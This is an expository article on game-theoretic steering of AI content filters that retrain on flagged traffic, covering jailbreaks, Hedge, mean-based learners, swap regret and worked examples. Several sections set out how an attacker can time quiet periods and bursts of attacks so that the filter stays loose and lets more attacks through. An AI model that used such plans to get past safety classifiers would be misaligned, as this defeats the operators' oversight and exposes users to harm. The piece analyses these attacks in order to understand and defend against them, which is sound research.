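# Can attackers steer AI content filters that retrain on flagged traffic?

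## Filters that learn from flagged traffic, and the game played against them

A content filter is a classifier that decides whether to allow or block the input or output of an AI system. Companies that offer large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, add filters because the model's own safety training can fail. Users have found many *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to help with requests it would normally refuse, and a filter gives the operator a second chance to catch them. Some operators retrain their filters on examples that a user, a reviewer or a second classifier has flagged, either because they look harmful or because the filter handled them wrongly. Retraining helps a filter keep up with new attacks, but it also means that the people who send it traffic, including attackers, supply part of its training data.

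*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of filters from the AI company Anthropic. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the model's answer as the model produces it. After each token (a word or piece of a word), the second filter scores how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the score passes a threshold.

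Such a filter can block a harmless item (a false positive) or let a harmful one through (a false negative). For a given classifier, lowering the threshold reduces false negatives and increases false positives. In automated tests by Sharma and colleagues, a model with filters refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts that the researchers had kept out of the training data, against 14% for the model without filters. The filters also raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The newer two-stage system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) refuses 0.05% of production traffic. On a service with ten million requests a day, 0.05% is 5,000 refusals, many of them presumably to people who meant no harm.

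A filter that never changes gets worse because the attacks change. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, describe how spammers learned to insert innocent words into their emails and break up suspicious words with punctuation, then moved on to new tricks once filter makers caught up. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023, trained a detector on the first month and ran it on the rest. Its false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. Nobody in that data was trying to beat this detector, so the increase reflects only the ordinary change in jailbreaks over time. An attacker who studied the filter could presumably do more damage sooner.

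### The update loop

Most operators who retrain go through some version of the following cycle.

1. Traffic arrives, most of it from ordinary users and some of it from attackers.
2. The current version of the filter scores each item and allows or blocks it.
3. Some items get a flag. A user complains about a refusal, a reviewer finds a harmful answer in the logs, or a slower and more expensive classifier marks something that the filter missed.
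4. The operator turns flags into labels ("harmful" or "harmless") and adds the labelled examples to the training data.
5. The operator trains a new version, tests it and releases it. The next traffic then meets a different filter, and attackers may change what they send in response.

The update rule is the procedure that turns past examples and flags into the next version. It covers steps 3 to 5, and versions of it vary widely in how much they automate. Piet and colleagues tested one that involved no people after the first month. Every week the detector labelled the new traffic itself and was then retrained on those labels as if they were correct. With the threshold set to block one harmless query in a thousand, the share of jailbreaks that the detector missed fell from 4% to 0.3%. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described a loop with more human involvement, in which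 a bug bounty and other monitoring find new jailbreaks and the company trains a new classifier on synthetic jailbreaks that resemble them. Retraining soon after a new attack appears, usually on generated variants of it, is called *rapid response*.

Both loops depend on the filter being separate from the model it protects. Piet and colleagues point out that retraining a leading language model is slow and expensive, so its safety training often lags months behind the latest jailbreaks. An operator can replace a small classifier much more often.

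The researchers state that their good result for weekly retraining assumes an attacker who either does not know about the detector or does not adapt to it. They also found that self-labelling works because jailbreaks change gradually, and that it fails on completely new kinds. Neither condition can be relied on against an attacker who knows that the filter retrains. Dalvi and colleagues made the general point that methods for "concept drift", the machine-learning term for data that changes over time, do not allow for changes that depend on the classifier itself. When the changes do depend on the classifier, game theory is the natural tool.

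### The loop as a repeated game

In each round of a repeated game, two players choose actions at the same time and then collect payoffs. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, recommend this model for a filter that can retrain on data that includes its opponent's past actions. One round can stand for the period between two filter releases. The attacker's action is the traffic they send during that period, and the operator's action is the version of the filter they run.

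*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) calls a player who follows an update rule the *learner* and a player who plans against that rule the *optimizer*. Here the learner is the filter together with its operator, and the optimizer is the attacker. In much of the work on security games, the defender plans and the attacker reacts. When a filter retrains on traffic, the defender reacts instead, in a way that the attacker may be able to predict.

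A toy version with two actions per player is enough to introduce the main ideas. The operator can run a loose filter or a strict one, and the attacker can send harmful requests or stay quiet. Each cell of the table lists the attacker's payoff first and the operator's second.

| | Loose filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | 1, −1 | 0, −0.25 |
| **Stay quiet** | 0, 0 | 0, −0.25 |

An attack gets through the loose filter but not the strict one. The operator loses 0.25 in every round it uses the strict filter, whatever the attacker does, because that filter also blocks some ordinary users.

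A game is *zero-sum* if the two payoffs add up to zero in every cell, so one player's loss is always the other's gain. A *general-sum* game has no such restriction. The toy game is general-sum because, under a strict filter, the operator loses 0.25 and the attacker gains nothing from it.

Real filtering is probably not a zero-sum game either. Dalvi and colleagues assume that the adversary gains nothing from harmless items, whether or not the filter blocks them, while the operator loses something each time one is blocked by mistake. Brückner and colleagues give the example of a fraudster who profits from stolen account details, which is not the exact opposite of an email provider's goal of catching spam with almost no false positives. They add that a filter becomes too pessimistic if it treats such an opponent as trying to do as much damage as possible.

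In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) reach the same view about language models in work that trains an attacking model and a defending model against each other. They argue that if the attacker's reward were simply the defender's with the sign flipped, the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. They therefore reward the attacker when the defender complies with harmful requests or refuses harmless ones. This attacker wants more false positives, as someone trying to make a service useless might. Indifference to false positives is therefore common in these models of attackers but not universal, and in either case the two sides' interests are not exact opposites.

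One result seems to weaken the distinction. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2017) studies a general-sum game in which the attacker's payoff is the reward from the attack minus a penalty if detected. The defender's payoff is the negative of the attacker's, minus a penalty for false alarms. The paper shows that this game is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum one. The false-alarm penalty depends only on which classifier the defender picks, so adding it to the attacker's payoff doesn't change which attack is best against a given classifier. The Nash equilibria (pairs of strategies where neither player gains by changing alone) therefore stay the same.

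The toy game has this structure and shows how far the equivalence reaches. A *best response* is a strategy that earns a player the most against a given strategy of the other player. If the attacker attacks in a share *p* of rounds, the operator loses an average of *p* per round with the loose filter and 0.25 with the strict one, so the loose filter is the best response whenever *p* is below 0.25. In a Nash equilibrium, the operator always runs the strict filter and the attacker earns nothing. But suppose the attacker can commit to attacking at random in just under a quarter of rounds, and the operator best responds. The operator then leaves the filter loose, because it loses less to occasional successful attacks than it would to the strict filter's false positives, and the attacker earns almost 0.25 per round.

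That figure is the game's *Stackelberg value*, the most a player can earn per round by committing to a fixed strategy to which the other best responds. Deng and colleagues note that in a zero-sum game the Stackelberg value equals the Nash payoff. In the toy game, the Stackelberg value is 0.25 and the Nash payoff is 0. The equivalence with a zero-sum game therefore holds for players who take each other's strategy as given, but not for an attacker whose behaviour influences which filter the operator runs, as it does when the filter retrains.

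### Regret and the Hedge rule

An operator in the real world does not know the attacker's strategy and so cannot compute a best response to it. The operator has only past rounds to go on. The usual way to judge a rule for learning from past rounds is *regret*, which is how much better the best single fixed action would have done, in hindsight, than the learner did. Following Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, let $u_t(a)$ be the payoff that action $a$ would have earned in round $t$, and let $a_t$ be the action that the learner actually took. The regret per round after $n$ rounds is

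$$R_n = \max_a \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \bigl( u_t(a) - u_t(a_t) \bigr).$$

A *no-regret learner* is one whose regret per round goes to zero over time, whatever the other player does. Such a learner has to randomize, as Hartline shows in a short proof. If an opponent can predict the learner's next action with certainty, the opponent can give that action a reward of 0 and every other action a reward of 1, so regret per round never falls below one half.

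The standard example of a no-regret learner is the Hedge rule. Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*, introduced it with the story of a gambler who lets several friends bet for him and divides his money among them according to how well each has done so far. Hedge does the same with actions. If $U_{t-1}(a)$ is the total payoff that action $a$ would have earned before round $t$, the learner plays $a$ in round $t$ with probability

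$$p_t(a) = \frac{\exp(\eta\, U_{t-1}(a))}{\sum_b \exp(\eta\, U_{t-1}(b))}.$$

The number $\eta$ is the learning rate. A higher rate makes the learner adapt faster to recent results but also more sensitive to noise.

If the attacker in the toy game with $\eta = 1$ stays quiet for ten rounds, the strict filter accumulates a payoff of −2.5 and the loose filter 0, so Hedge picks the loose filter with probability 0.92. Each attack after that lowers the loose filter's total payoff by 0.75 more than the strict filter's. After three attacks, Hedge still picks the loose filter with probability 0.56, and the probability falls below a half, to 0.38, only after the fourth. Hedge reacts late because the totals still include the ten quiet rounds. This reliance on totals is typical of *mean-based* learners such as Hedge, which rarely play an action whose total past payoff is clearly lower than another's.

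For payoffs between 0 and $h$ and a choice of $k$ actions, Hartline shows that a well-chosen learning rate keeps the expected regret per round below $2h\sqrt{(\ln k)/n}$ over $n$ rounds. How useful this bound is depends on what counts as a round. With ten candidate filters and 10,000 rounds, it is about 3% of the payoff range. If each round is a weekly release, a year has only 52 rounds and the bound is 42%, which guarantees very little.

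Hedge also simplifies what operators do. It keeps a running score for each of a short list of finished filters, whereas Anthropic and Piet and colleagues train a classifier on labelled examples. In the form given here, Hedge also requires a record of what every action would have earned in every round. An operator learns about errors mainly through flags, so a harmful answer that nobody flags never enters the totals. Hedge is still useful because it makes "do more of what has worked" precise enough to prove things about, and retraining on past errors is at least loosely a policy of that kind.

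### What a no-regret guarantee leaves out

In the fourteen-round example, with ten quiet rounds and four with attacks, the operator's expected total under Hedge is about −3.97. The best fixed action in hindsight is the strict filter, with −3.5. Regret is therefore about 0.47 in total, or 0.03 per round, and by this standard the operator did well. But the calculation takes the traffic as given, so the result is the same whether the attacker was quiet at first by chance or was waiting for the filter to loosen. The comparison also assumes that the attacker would have sent the same four attacks against a filter that had been strict from the start, though a sensible attacker might have tried something else or gone elsewhere.

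*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) shows that a learner can suffer the maximum loss in every round after the first and still have zero regret. In its example, an opponent looks at the learner's first action. If it is one particular action, the opponent imposes the maximum loss in every later round, whatever the learner does. Otherwise there is never any loss. A learner who starts with the wrong action has zero regret because every fixed action would have done equally badly in the rounds that actually followed, even though a different first action would have avoided all loss.

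Regret has a clear meaning against an opponent who fixes all their moves in advance, but *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) states that it has no natural interpretation against one who adapts. Arora and colleagues propose replacing it with *policy regret*, which compares the learner's results with what would have happened if the learner had played one fixed action throughout and the opponent had reacted to that. This measure is more relevant to a filter. However, they prove that no learner who sees only the payoff of its own actions can keep policy regret low against every adaptive opponent, unless the opponent's memory only goes back a limited way.

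In a zero-sum game the gap would matter less, because guaranteeing the operator a minimum payoff also caps the attacker's. Filtering is general-sum, so an operator can have almost no regret while the attacker does very well. Deng and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, an optimizer can earn close to the Stackelberg value per round against any no-regret learner, even if it plays one well-chosen strategy throughout and lets the learner adapt.

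*Steering* is more ambitious. It means choosing one's behaviour now to change what the learner does later. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) describes an optimizer who knows both players' payoffs and the update rule, and who may give up reward in early rounds to collect more later. As they observe, a no-regret guarantee compares the learner with one fixed action on the same sequence of payoffs, and it has little bearing on an opponent who chose that sequence strategically. For a content filter, the open question is whether an attacker who understands the update rule can choose today's traffic so that later versions of the filter let through more than the Stackelberg value already allows.

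## How an attacker steers a filter that follows past averages

Against many common update rules, an attacker can earn more than the Stackelberg value. Deng and colleagues prove that if the learner follows past averages and has at least three actions, the extra gain in some games grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the learner has only two actions, like the loose and strict filters in the toy game, the attacker gains nothing beyond the Stackelberg value by steering.

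### Mean-based learners

Learners that follow past averages are the mean-based learners mentioned earlier, and their formal definition comes from Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*. With $U_{t-1}(a)$ for total past payoffs and $p_t(a)$ for probabilities, as in the Hedge rule, a learner is *γ-mean-based* over $n$ rounds if, for every round $t$ and every pair of actions $a$ and $b$,

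$$U_{t-1}(a) < U_{t-1}(b) - \gamma n \;\Longrightarrow\; p_t(a) \le \gamma.$$

The number γ sets both how far an action must fall behind and how often the learner may still play it then. A learner is *mean-based* if γ shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

Hedge has this property because an action's probability shrinks exponentially as its total falls further behind. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 1,000 rounds, an action that trails by 34 points has a probability of at most 3.4%, so γ is about 0.034. Braverman and colleagues list two other standard algorithms with the property. Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader adds random noise to each total and plays the action with the highest result. EXP3 is a variant of Hedge for settings where only the chosen action's payoff is visible and the others must be estimated.

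A mean-based learner is not always a no-regret learner. The simplest mean-based rule, fictitious play, always picks the action with the highest total (the *leader*), and an opponent who can predict its choices can cause it large regret. If an operator retrains a filter from scratch and weights every past example equally, the filter is probably closer to fictitious play than to Hedge.

### A seller who starts by giving the item away

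Braverman and colleagues studied a seller who offers one item per round to a buyer who uses a learning algorithm to choose bids. In their main example, the item's value to the buyer varies at random. It is worth 0.25 in half of the rounds, 0.5 in a quarter and 1 in the remaining quarter. Over 1,200 rounds, a seller who always charges the same price can earn at most 300 on average. A price of 0.25 sells every time, 0.5 sells half the time and 1 sells a quarter of the time, so each brings in an average of 0.25 per round.

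The seller can do better by changing the price once. In each round, the buyer can bid 1, which wins the item, or 0, which loses it and costs nothing. The seller charges a winning bidder nothing for the first 600 rounds and 1 for the last 600.

The buyer keeps a separate record for each possible value of the item. When the item is worth 1, bidding 1 never loses money. When it is worth 0.5, the buyer gains 0.5 each time in the first half and loses 0.5 each time in the second, so the record of bidding 1 stays positive until the end and the buyer keeps overpaying. When it is worth 0.25, the buyer gains 0.25 each time in the first half and then loses 0.75 each time, so the early gains run out at round 800 and the buyer stops. The seller earns 200 between rounds 601 and 800, when the buyer always pays, and another 200 in the last 400 rounds, when the buyer pays half the time, for a total of 400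 instead of 300.

The seller can earn close to 600, the items' full value to the buyer, by offering more bids, each with its own well-timed free period. The seller can set this plan before the first round, and it works for any distribution of values. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to auctions with several mean-based buyers, where the seller does not know exactly which algorithm the buyers use.

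The buyer has no regret. With a value of 0.5, for example, it ends up no better or worse off than if it had never bid. Its behaviour looks foolish only to someone who knows the seller's plan. As Braverman and colleagues point out, a buyer who sees the price jump cannot tell whether the high price is the new norm or an anomaly. An operator who sees a burst of attacks after a quiet period has the same problem.

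The damage is smaller if the buyer never bids more than the item is worth. The free-item trick then fails, but in the same example a seller can still earn 350 by lowering the minimum winning bid partway through, because buyers who value the item at 1 keep making the higher bid, which has the better past average. At least one no-regret algorithm prevents any seller from doing noticeably better than the best fixed price, so the weakness comes from following averages and is not common to all no-regret learning.

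### A worked example with 1,000 rounds

Deng and colleagues extended the idea from auctions to games in general. In their example, the optimizer has two actions and the learner has three. Each cell lists the optimizer's payoff first.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

In the original, the learner's payoff for Top and Left is the square root of γ, so the 0.1 used here corresponds to a γ of 0.01.

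The optimizer wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, which gives it a payoff of 2. But a learner who expects Bottom more than half the time prefers Mid, and then the optimizer loses 2. If the optimizer commits to Bottom half the time or less, none of the learner's three actions gives the optimizer an average payoff above 0. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

Suppose the optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, against a learner that always plays the action that would have earned the most so far. The table shows the running total for each of the learner's actions.

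| After round | Left | Mid | Right | Leader | Optimizer's earnings so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 25 | −250 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Left and Right tie | 0 |
| 750 | −200 | −250 | 0 | Right | 400 |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | Mid and Right tie | 900 |

During the first half, the learner plays Left and the optimizer earns nothing, while these rounds push Mid's total down to −500. When the optimizer switches to Bottom, Mid becomes the learner's best action, but its total needs 500 rounds to return to zero. Left loses its small lead after 50 rounds, which leaves Right with the highest total. For the next 450 rounds, the learner plays Right and earns 0 per round when Mid would have earned it 1, and the optimizer earns 2 per round.

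The learner's total is 0. It gained 50 with Left in the first half, lost 50 with Left after the switch and earned nothing with Right. The best fixed actions in hindsight, Mid and Right, also total 0, so the learner has no regret.

According to the theorem, the optimizer earns about 1 per round in the limit of very long games. As the number of rounds grows, γ shrinks, Left's lead shrinks with it, and the 50 wasted rounds become a negligible share of the total. That rate would give 1,000 over 1,000 rounds, but the 0.1 payoff reduces the total to 900. The optimizer earns less against Hedge, which randomizes when two totals are close. By direct calculation, the same plan earns about 880 against Hedge with a learning rate of 1 and about 730 with a rate of 0.1, both far above the Stackelberg value of 0.

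Whether the optimizer keeps its gain depends on when the game ends. If it kept playing Bottom after round 1,000, Mid would take the lead and the optimizer would lose 2 per round, giving back its 900 within 450 rounds. It could keep the 900 by alternating Top and Bottom, which keeps Right in play and earns 0 on average. It could not easily repeat the trick, because Left now trails by 450 and gains only 0.1 each time the optimizer plays Top. The optimizer can therefore make this gain only once, unless something resets the learner's totals.

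### Steering as a path through the learner's totals

The table suggests a general way to plan against a mean-based learner. The learner's next action depends almost entirely on its running totals, so those totals describe its *state*, and each action by the optimizer moves that state in a known direction. Deng and colleagues therefore treat steering as a *control problem*, the kind engineers face when they choose a sequence of inputs to move a machine along the most profitable path.

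If the learner has $N$ actions, its state is a point with $N$ coordinates, one for each total. The space divides into $N$ regions according to which action leads. A plan is a list of steps, each of which tells the optimizer to play some mixture of actions $\alpha_i$ for a share $t_i$ of the rounds. During a step, the state moves in a straight line, and the optimizer earns whatever that mixture pays against the current leader. If $b_i$ is the leader during step $i$ and $u_O$ is the optimizer's payoff, a plan earns an average per round of

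$$\sum_i t_i \, u_O(\alpha_i, b_i).$$

Steps that cross from one region to another count as two.

Three facts simplify the search for a good plan. Only the differences between totals matter, which removes one coordinate. In the worked example, the state is therefore a point on a plane, with Left's lead over Right on one axis and Mid's lead over Right on the other. The path runs from (0, 0) to (50, −500) and then to (−450, 0), crossing from Left's region into Right's and stopping at the border of Mid's. The optimizer can also merge consecutive steps within one region into a single mixed step without changing the payoff, so a plan only needs to change direction at a border. Scaling every step by the same factor also leaves the average payoff unchanged.

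Deng and colleagues prove that an optimizer can secure the best value of this control problem per round, up to an arbitrarily small loss, against any mean-based learner. No plan fixed in advance can guarantee more against all of them. An attacker who fixes a plan in advance would need to know the payoffs but would not need to watch how the filter responds. Deng and colleagues do not give a general solution to the control problem. They conjecture that the best plan always either takes at most $N$ steps from the starting point or repeats a cycle of at most $N$ steps, possibly on a growing scale.

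### Filters that can allow, restrict or block

Many filters can do more than allow or block a request. For example, an operator might let a model answer a doubtful request only in general terms. Three actions are enough for steering to be possible, but only if the payoffs also have the right structure.

The learner's payoffs in the worked example fit a filter surprisingly well if Top is a quiet round, Bottom is an attack, and Left, Right and Mid mean allow, restrict and block. Restricting is then neutral, allowing is slightly better than restricting in quiet rounds and bad under attack, and blocking is the reverse of allowing, on a larger scale. The optimizer's payoffs do not fit an attacker. The optimizer gets 2 from an attack that the filter restricts and nothing from one that the filter allows, and it is hard to think of an attacker with those preferences. The example proves that steering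 can benefit the optimizer in some game, but it is little evidence about filtering.

Adding a middle response, "restrict", makes the earlier toy game more natural. Suppose restricting lowers the operator's payoff by 0.05 per round because it inconveniences ordinary users, and halves both an attack's value to the attacker and the harm it does. "Allow" and "block" have the same payoffs as the loose and strict filters, respectively.

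| | Allow | Restrict | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | 1, −1 | 0.5, −0.55 | 0, −0.25 |
| **Stay quiet** | 0, 0 | 0, −0.05 | 0, −0.25 |

If the attacker commits to attacking in a fixed share of rounds, the operator's best response is to allow when that share is below 10%, restrict between 10% and 40%, and block above 40%. The attacker does best at just under 40%, where the operator still restricts and each attack earns half a point. This gives a Stackelberg value of 0.2 points per round, or 180 points over 900 rounds.

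To steer a filter that always chooses the action with the best average so far, an attacker can stay quiet for 540 rounds and then attack for the remaining 360. The operator's totals over these rounds develop as follows.

| After round | Allow | Restrict | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 540 | 0 | −27 | −135 |
| 600 | −60 | −60 | −150 |
| 900 | −360 | −225 | −225 |

The attacker earns 60 from the first 60 attacks, which the filter allows, and 150 from the other 300, which it restricts. The total is 210, about 17% more than the Stackelberg value. The same plan earns about 209 against Hedge with a learning rate of 1 and about 200 with a rate of 0.1. The operator loses 225 and has no regret, since always restricting or always blocking would have lost just as much. If the operator had started blocking at the first attack, it would have lost only 90.

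So steering can benefit an attacker with the usual goals in a game that resembles filtering. This doesn't depend on these exact numbers, but the operator has to prefer the middle response at moderate attack rates, and a restricted answer has to keep enough of its value for the attacker. The gain is modest, though, and the third response still helps, since the Stackelberg value over 900 rounds is 225 in the two-response version.

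The payoffs are invented, so finding out whether a given filter has this weakness would require measuring the real ones. The game also treats all attackers as one player. On a service with many independent attackers, one of them staying quiet would barely change the filter's totals, so the long quiet period would require either coordination or a kind of attack that nobody else is using.

### How hard it is to find the best plan

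The three-response game is small enough to solve by hand. In larger games, finding the best plan can be computationally infeasible, even for an optimizer who knows everything about the learner. The results below all assume P ≠ NP, the widely believed conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but no quick method for finding them.

*Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) gave the first such result, showing that exact planning against fictitious play is hard. The proof concerns only the difference between earning the maximum in every round and missing it in one, so it left open whether an optimizer could easily come close to the maximum.

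Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, proved a stronger result for Hedge. No method whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of rounds can always get within a certain fixed amount per round of the best plan. They built games in which planning well amounts to solving a version of the travelling salesman problem, finding the best tour through a set of cities. The optimizer's actions are roads, and it gets the most reward by following a good tour and repeating each road for a set number of rounds. If it uses any city too often, the learner switches to responses that give the optimizer nothing for the rest of the game. The result holds even when Hedge changes slowly because its learning rate is very low. But because the known limits on approximating this version of the salesman problem are weak, the proof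 only rules out guarantees above roughly 99.9% of the best possible reward.

Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis later extended the hardness result to mean-based learners in general, provided that γ falls fast enough as the game gets longer. The extended result also holds if the optimizer may randomize in every round. Their proof starts from a different problem, finding a large set of points in a network with no links between them.

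In this game, the optimizer can "activate" or "harvest" each point, and the learner has one response per point that rewards the optimizer for harvesting there. An opening phase lowers the totals of all these responses to −$k$, where $k$ is a large number. Activating a point for $3k/2$ rounds raises its response's total to $k/2$, the highest of any response. The optimizer then harvests there for $k/2$ rounds, earning about 1 each time, until the total is back to zero. It repeats this at other points, exploiting the same lag as in the worked example. Each link between two points also has an alarm response. If the optimizer activates both ends of a link, the alarm's total becomes the highest and the harvest fails. A profitable plan therefore needs many points with no links between them, and finding such a set is hard. The constants in this proof imply that no fast method can guarantee even 30%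 of the best plan's reward in these games, a much larger gap than the salesman argument gives.

These results give an operator little reassurance, because both proofs are about the worst case, in games built for the purpose whose number of actions grows with the number of rounds. A filter with three responses is very different from those games. Assos and colleagues list several settings where the optimizer has efficient methods, including games against Hedge where each player has two actions, games against learners with a short memory, and the auctions described above. They leave open whether there is a method whose running time grows steeply only with the smaller of the two players' numbers of actions. Such a method would make it practical to plan against a filter with few responses.

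More importantly, an attacker doesn't need the best plan, so they have no reason to try to prove that no better one exists, which may be very hard. They can quickly compute the Stackelberg strategy by linear programming, a standard optimization technique, and anything they earn beyond what it yields is extra. The profitable plans in the auction, the worked example and the three-response game each change course only once.

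The hard games may also become easier if their payoffs change slightly. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis note that their construction relies on exactly specified payoffs, and they ask how much random noise it can withstand and whether noisier games would allow efficient planning. Real payoffs are never that exact. But an attacker usually has to estimate the operator's payoffs, a separate obstacle that these hardness results leave out because they assume full knowledge.

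## When predicting the filter gains the attacker nothing extra

Steering helps the attacker only in some games. Deng and colleagues prove that an optimizer facing a no-regret learner can get no more than the Stackelberg value, plus an amount per round that shrinks to zero, if any one of three conditions holds: the two players' payoffs always add up to the same number, the learner has no *swap regret* (a stricter measure, defined below), or the learner has only two actions. The two-action case is the closest to an ordinary filter, which either allows or blocks each item.

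### A filter that can only allow or block

Suppose all the requests in some category look alike to a filter, so in each round it allows or blocks whatever arrives. Using invented numbers, say the operator loses 9 points for each attack let through, 1 point for each harmless request blocked, and nothing for correct decisions. The attacker earns a point for each attack that gets through. Allowing is then at least as good for the operator as blocking when attacks make up no more than 10% of the category.

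Over 1,000 requests, an attacker who mixes in attacks at a steady 10% gets 100 through. A patient attacker might instead send 900 harmless requests first and then 100 attacks. After the harmless requests, a filter that always blocked would have lost 900 points, and one that always allowed would have lost none. A filter that follows past averages therefore keeps allowing requests until its losses from attacks reach 900 points. That takes 100 attacks, so the patient attacker also gets 100 through.

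No other schedule does noticeably better. Suppose the filter lets through $a$ attacks and $h$ harmless requests. Blocking everything would have saved it $9a$ points and cost it an extra $h$, so its total regret is at least $9a - h$. If $R$ is the most total regret the filter can have, then $9a - h \le R$. Since $a + h$ is at most 1,000,

$$a \le 100 + \frac{R}{10}.$$

For Hedge with a well-chosen learning rate, Hartline's bound on $R$ is about 474 over 1,000 requests, which would allow 147 attacks on average. Over 100,000 requests, the same calculation gives 10,474 attacks, less than 5% above the 10,000 under steady mixing.

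Even when the attacker gets only the Stackelberg value, 100 attacks succeed and the operator loses 900 points, as much as if it had blocked all 900 harmless requests. The result limits what an attacker gains by planning ahead, but it doesn't reduce the harm from the simplest strategy. A more discerning filter would. The inequality $9a - h \le R$ means that an attacker can get roughly one attack through for every nine harmless requests that the filter can't tell apart from attacks. If only 90 harmless requests resembled attacks, the maximum number of successful attacks would fall from 100 to about 10, plus the allowance for regret. All of this assumes that the operator finds out about every attack that got through.

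### Swap regret and the two-action proof

Ordinary regret compares the learner with one fixed action for the whole game. Swap regret also asks whether the learner should have replaced each action with another whenever it played it. Over $n$ rounds, the total is

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \bigl( u_t(\pi(a_t)) - u_t(a_t) \bigr),$$

where the function $\pi$ assigns a replacement to every action, possibly the action itself. Peng and Rubinstein (2023), in *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria*, explain the idea with a weather forecaster. If it rains on half of the days for which she forecast a 30% chance, she regrets not having said 50% on those days, even if no single forecast would have suited the whole year.

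The allow–restrict–block filter in the previous section ended its 900 rounds with no regret but high swap regret. It restricted in 300 rounds, all of which had attacks, and lost 165 points in them. It would have lost only 75 by blocking instead. The difference of 90 is its swap regret, and this mistake made steering profitable.

To show that a learner without swap regret can't be steered, Deng and colleagues group the rounds by the learner's action. For each action $b$, they average the optimizer's play over the rounds in which the learner chose $b$, which gives one mixed strategy. If $b$ is a best response to that strategy, the optimizer earned no more than the Stackelberg value per round, because it could have committed to the same strategy and received the same response. If $b$ is not a best response, the learner would have gained by swapping it for a better action in those rounds. A learner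 with almost no swap regret can have very few such rounds, so they add almost nothing to the optimizer's average payoff.

The two-action result holds because a no-regret learner that can only "allow" or "block" also has no swap regret. Its regret can be measured against always allowing, always blocking, or doing the opposite of what it did in every round. The third regret is exactly the sum of the first two, which a no-regret learner keeps small. With a third action, "restrict", a no-regret learner can still have swap regret, because it can have regret for not blocking when it restricted without having regret for any fixed action.

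Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022), in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, prove a converse. If a learning algorithm can end up with swap regret $R$, there is a game in which an optimizer playing against it earns $R/2$ more than the Stackelberg value. For the filter with a swap regret of 90, that would be 45 points. The proof constructs this game by setting the optimizer's payoff to half of what the learner would gain from the best swap, so a real attacker may well get less. The attacker in the three-response game gained 30 points.

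A no-regret filter limits the attacker's gain even without a swap-regret guarantee. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) gives a linear program for the most that an optimizer can earn per round against any no-regret learner. Solving it for the three-response game gives 210 points over 900 rounds, the same as the patient plan earned. In that game, low regret alone limits the attacker to about 210 points, and low swap regret lowers the limit to about 180.

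### When one side's loss is the other's gain

The proof for constant-sum games is even shorter. Over a whole game, the optimizer's actions average out to some mixed strategy, and a no-regret learner earns nearly as much as it would by best responding to that mixture. Because the two payoffs add up to a constant, the optimizer earns about what it would have earned by committing to the mixture, which is at most the Stackelberg value.

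The payoffs have to add up to a constant; strategic equivalence to a zero-sum game is not enough. Dritsoula and colleagues proved that equivalence for games with the same structure as the three-response game, yet steering earned 210 points in that game, compared with a Stackelberg value of 180.

Even in a zero-sum game, the optimizer can earn a little more than the value of the game. Its total over $T$ rounds can exceed $T$ times the value by as much as the learner's total regret. *No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) shows how to earn a surplus of that order against a learner that uses Follow-the-Regularized-Leader, a family of algorithms that includes Hedge, with a fixed learning rate η. The paper identifies two sources of surplus.

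*Active surplus* comes from the learner's delayed reaction to changes. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) illustrates it with a goalkeeper who leans towards the side that would have saved the most kicks so far. Suppose he uses Hedge with a learning rate η of 0.1, saves every kick on the side he dives to, and faces a kicker who alternates between left and right. After each kick to the left, he dives left with probability 0.525, so the next kick, to the right, scores with that probability. The totals for the two sides are then level again, and the cycle repeats. Over *T* = 1,000 kicks, the kicker scores 512.5 goals on average instead of 500. Active surplus grows in proportion to η*T*.

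*Passive surplus* comes from the time a learner takes to drop bad actions. Suppose the goalkeeper can also stay in the middle, which never saves anything, and the kicker mixes left and right evenly. A goalkeeper using Hedge starts by staying in the middle a third of the time. By direct calculation, these early mistakes give the kicker about 4 extra goals in total, however long the match lasts. Halving the learning rate η doubles this to about 8, because passive surplus is proportional to 1/η.

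The operator can't shrink both at once, but a learning rate proportional to 1/√*T* balances them, making each of order √*T*. Over a million rounds, each is about 1,000 points, or 0.001 points per round, before constant factors.

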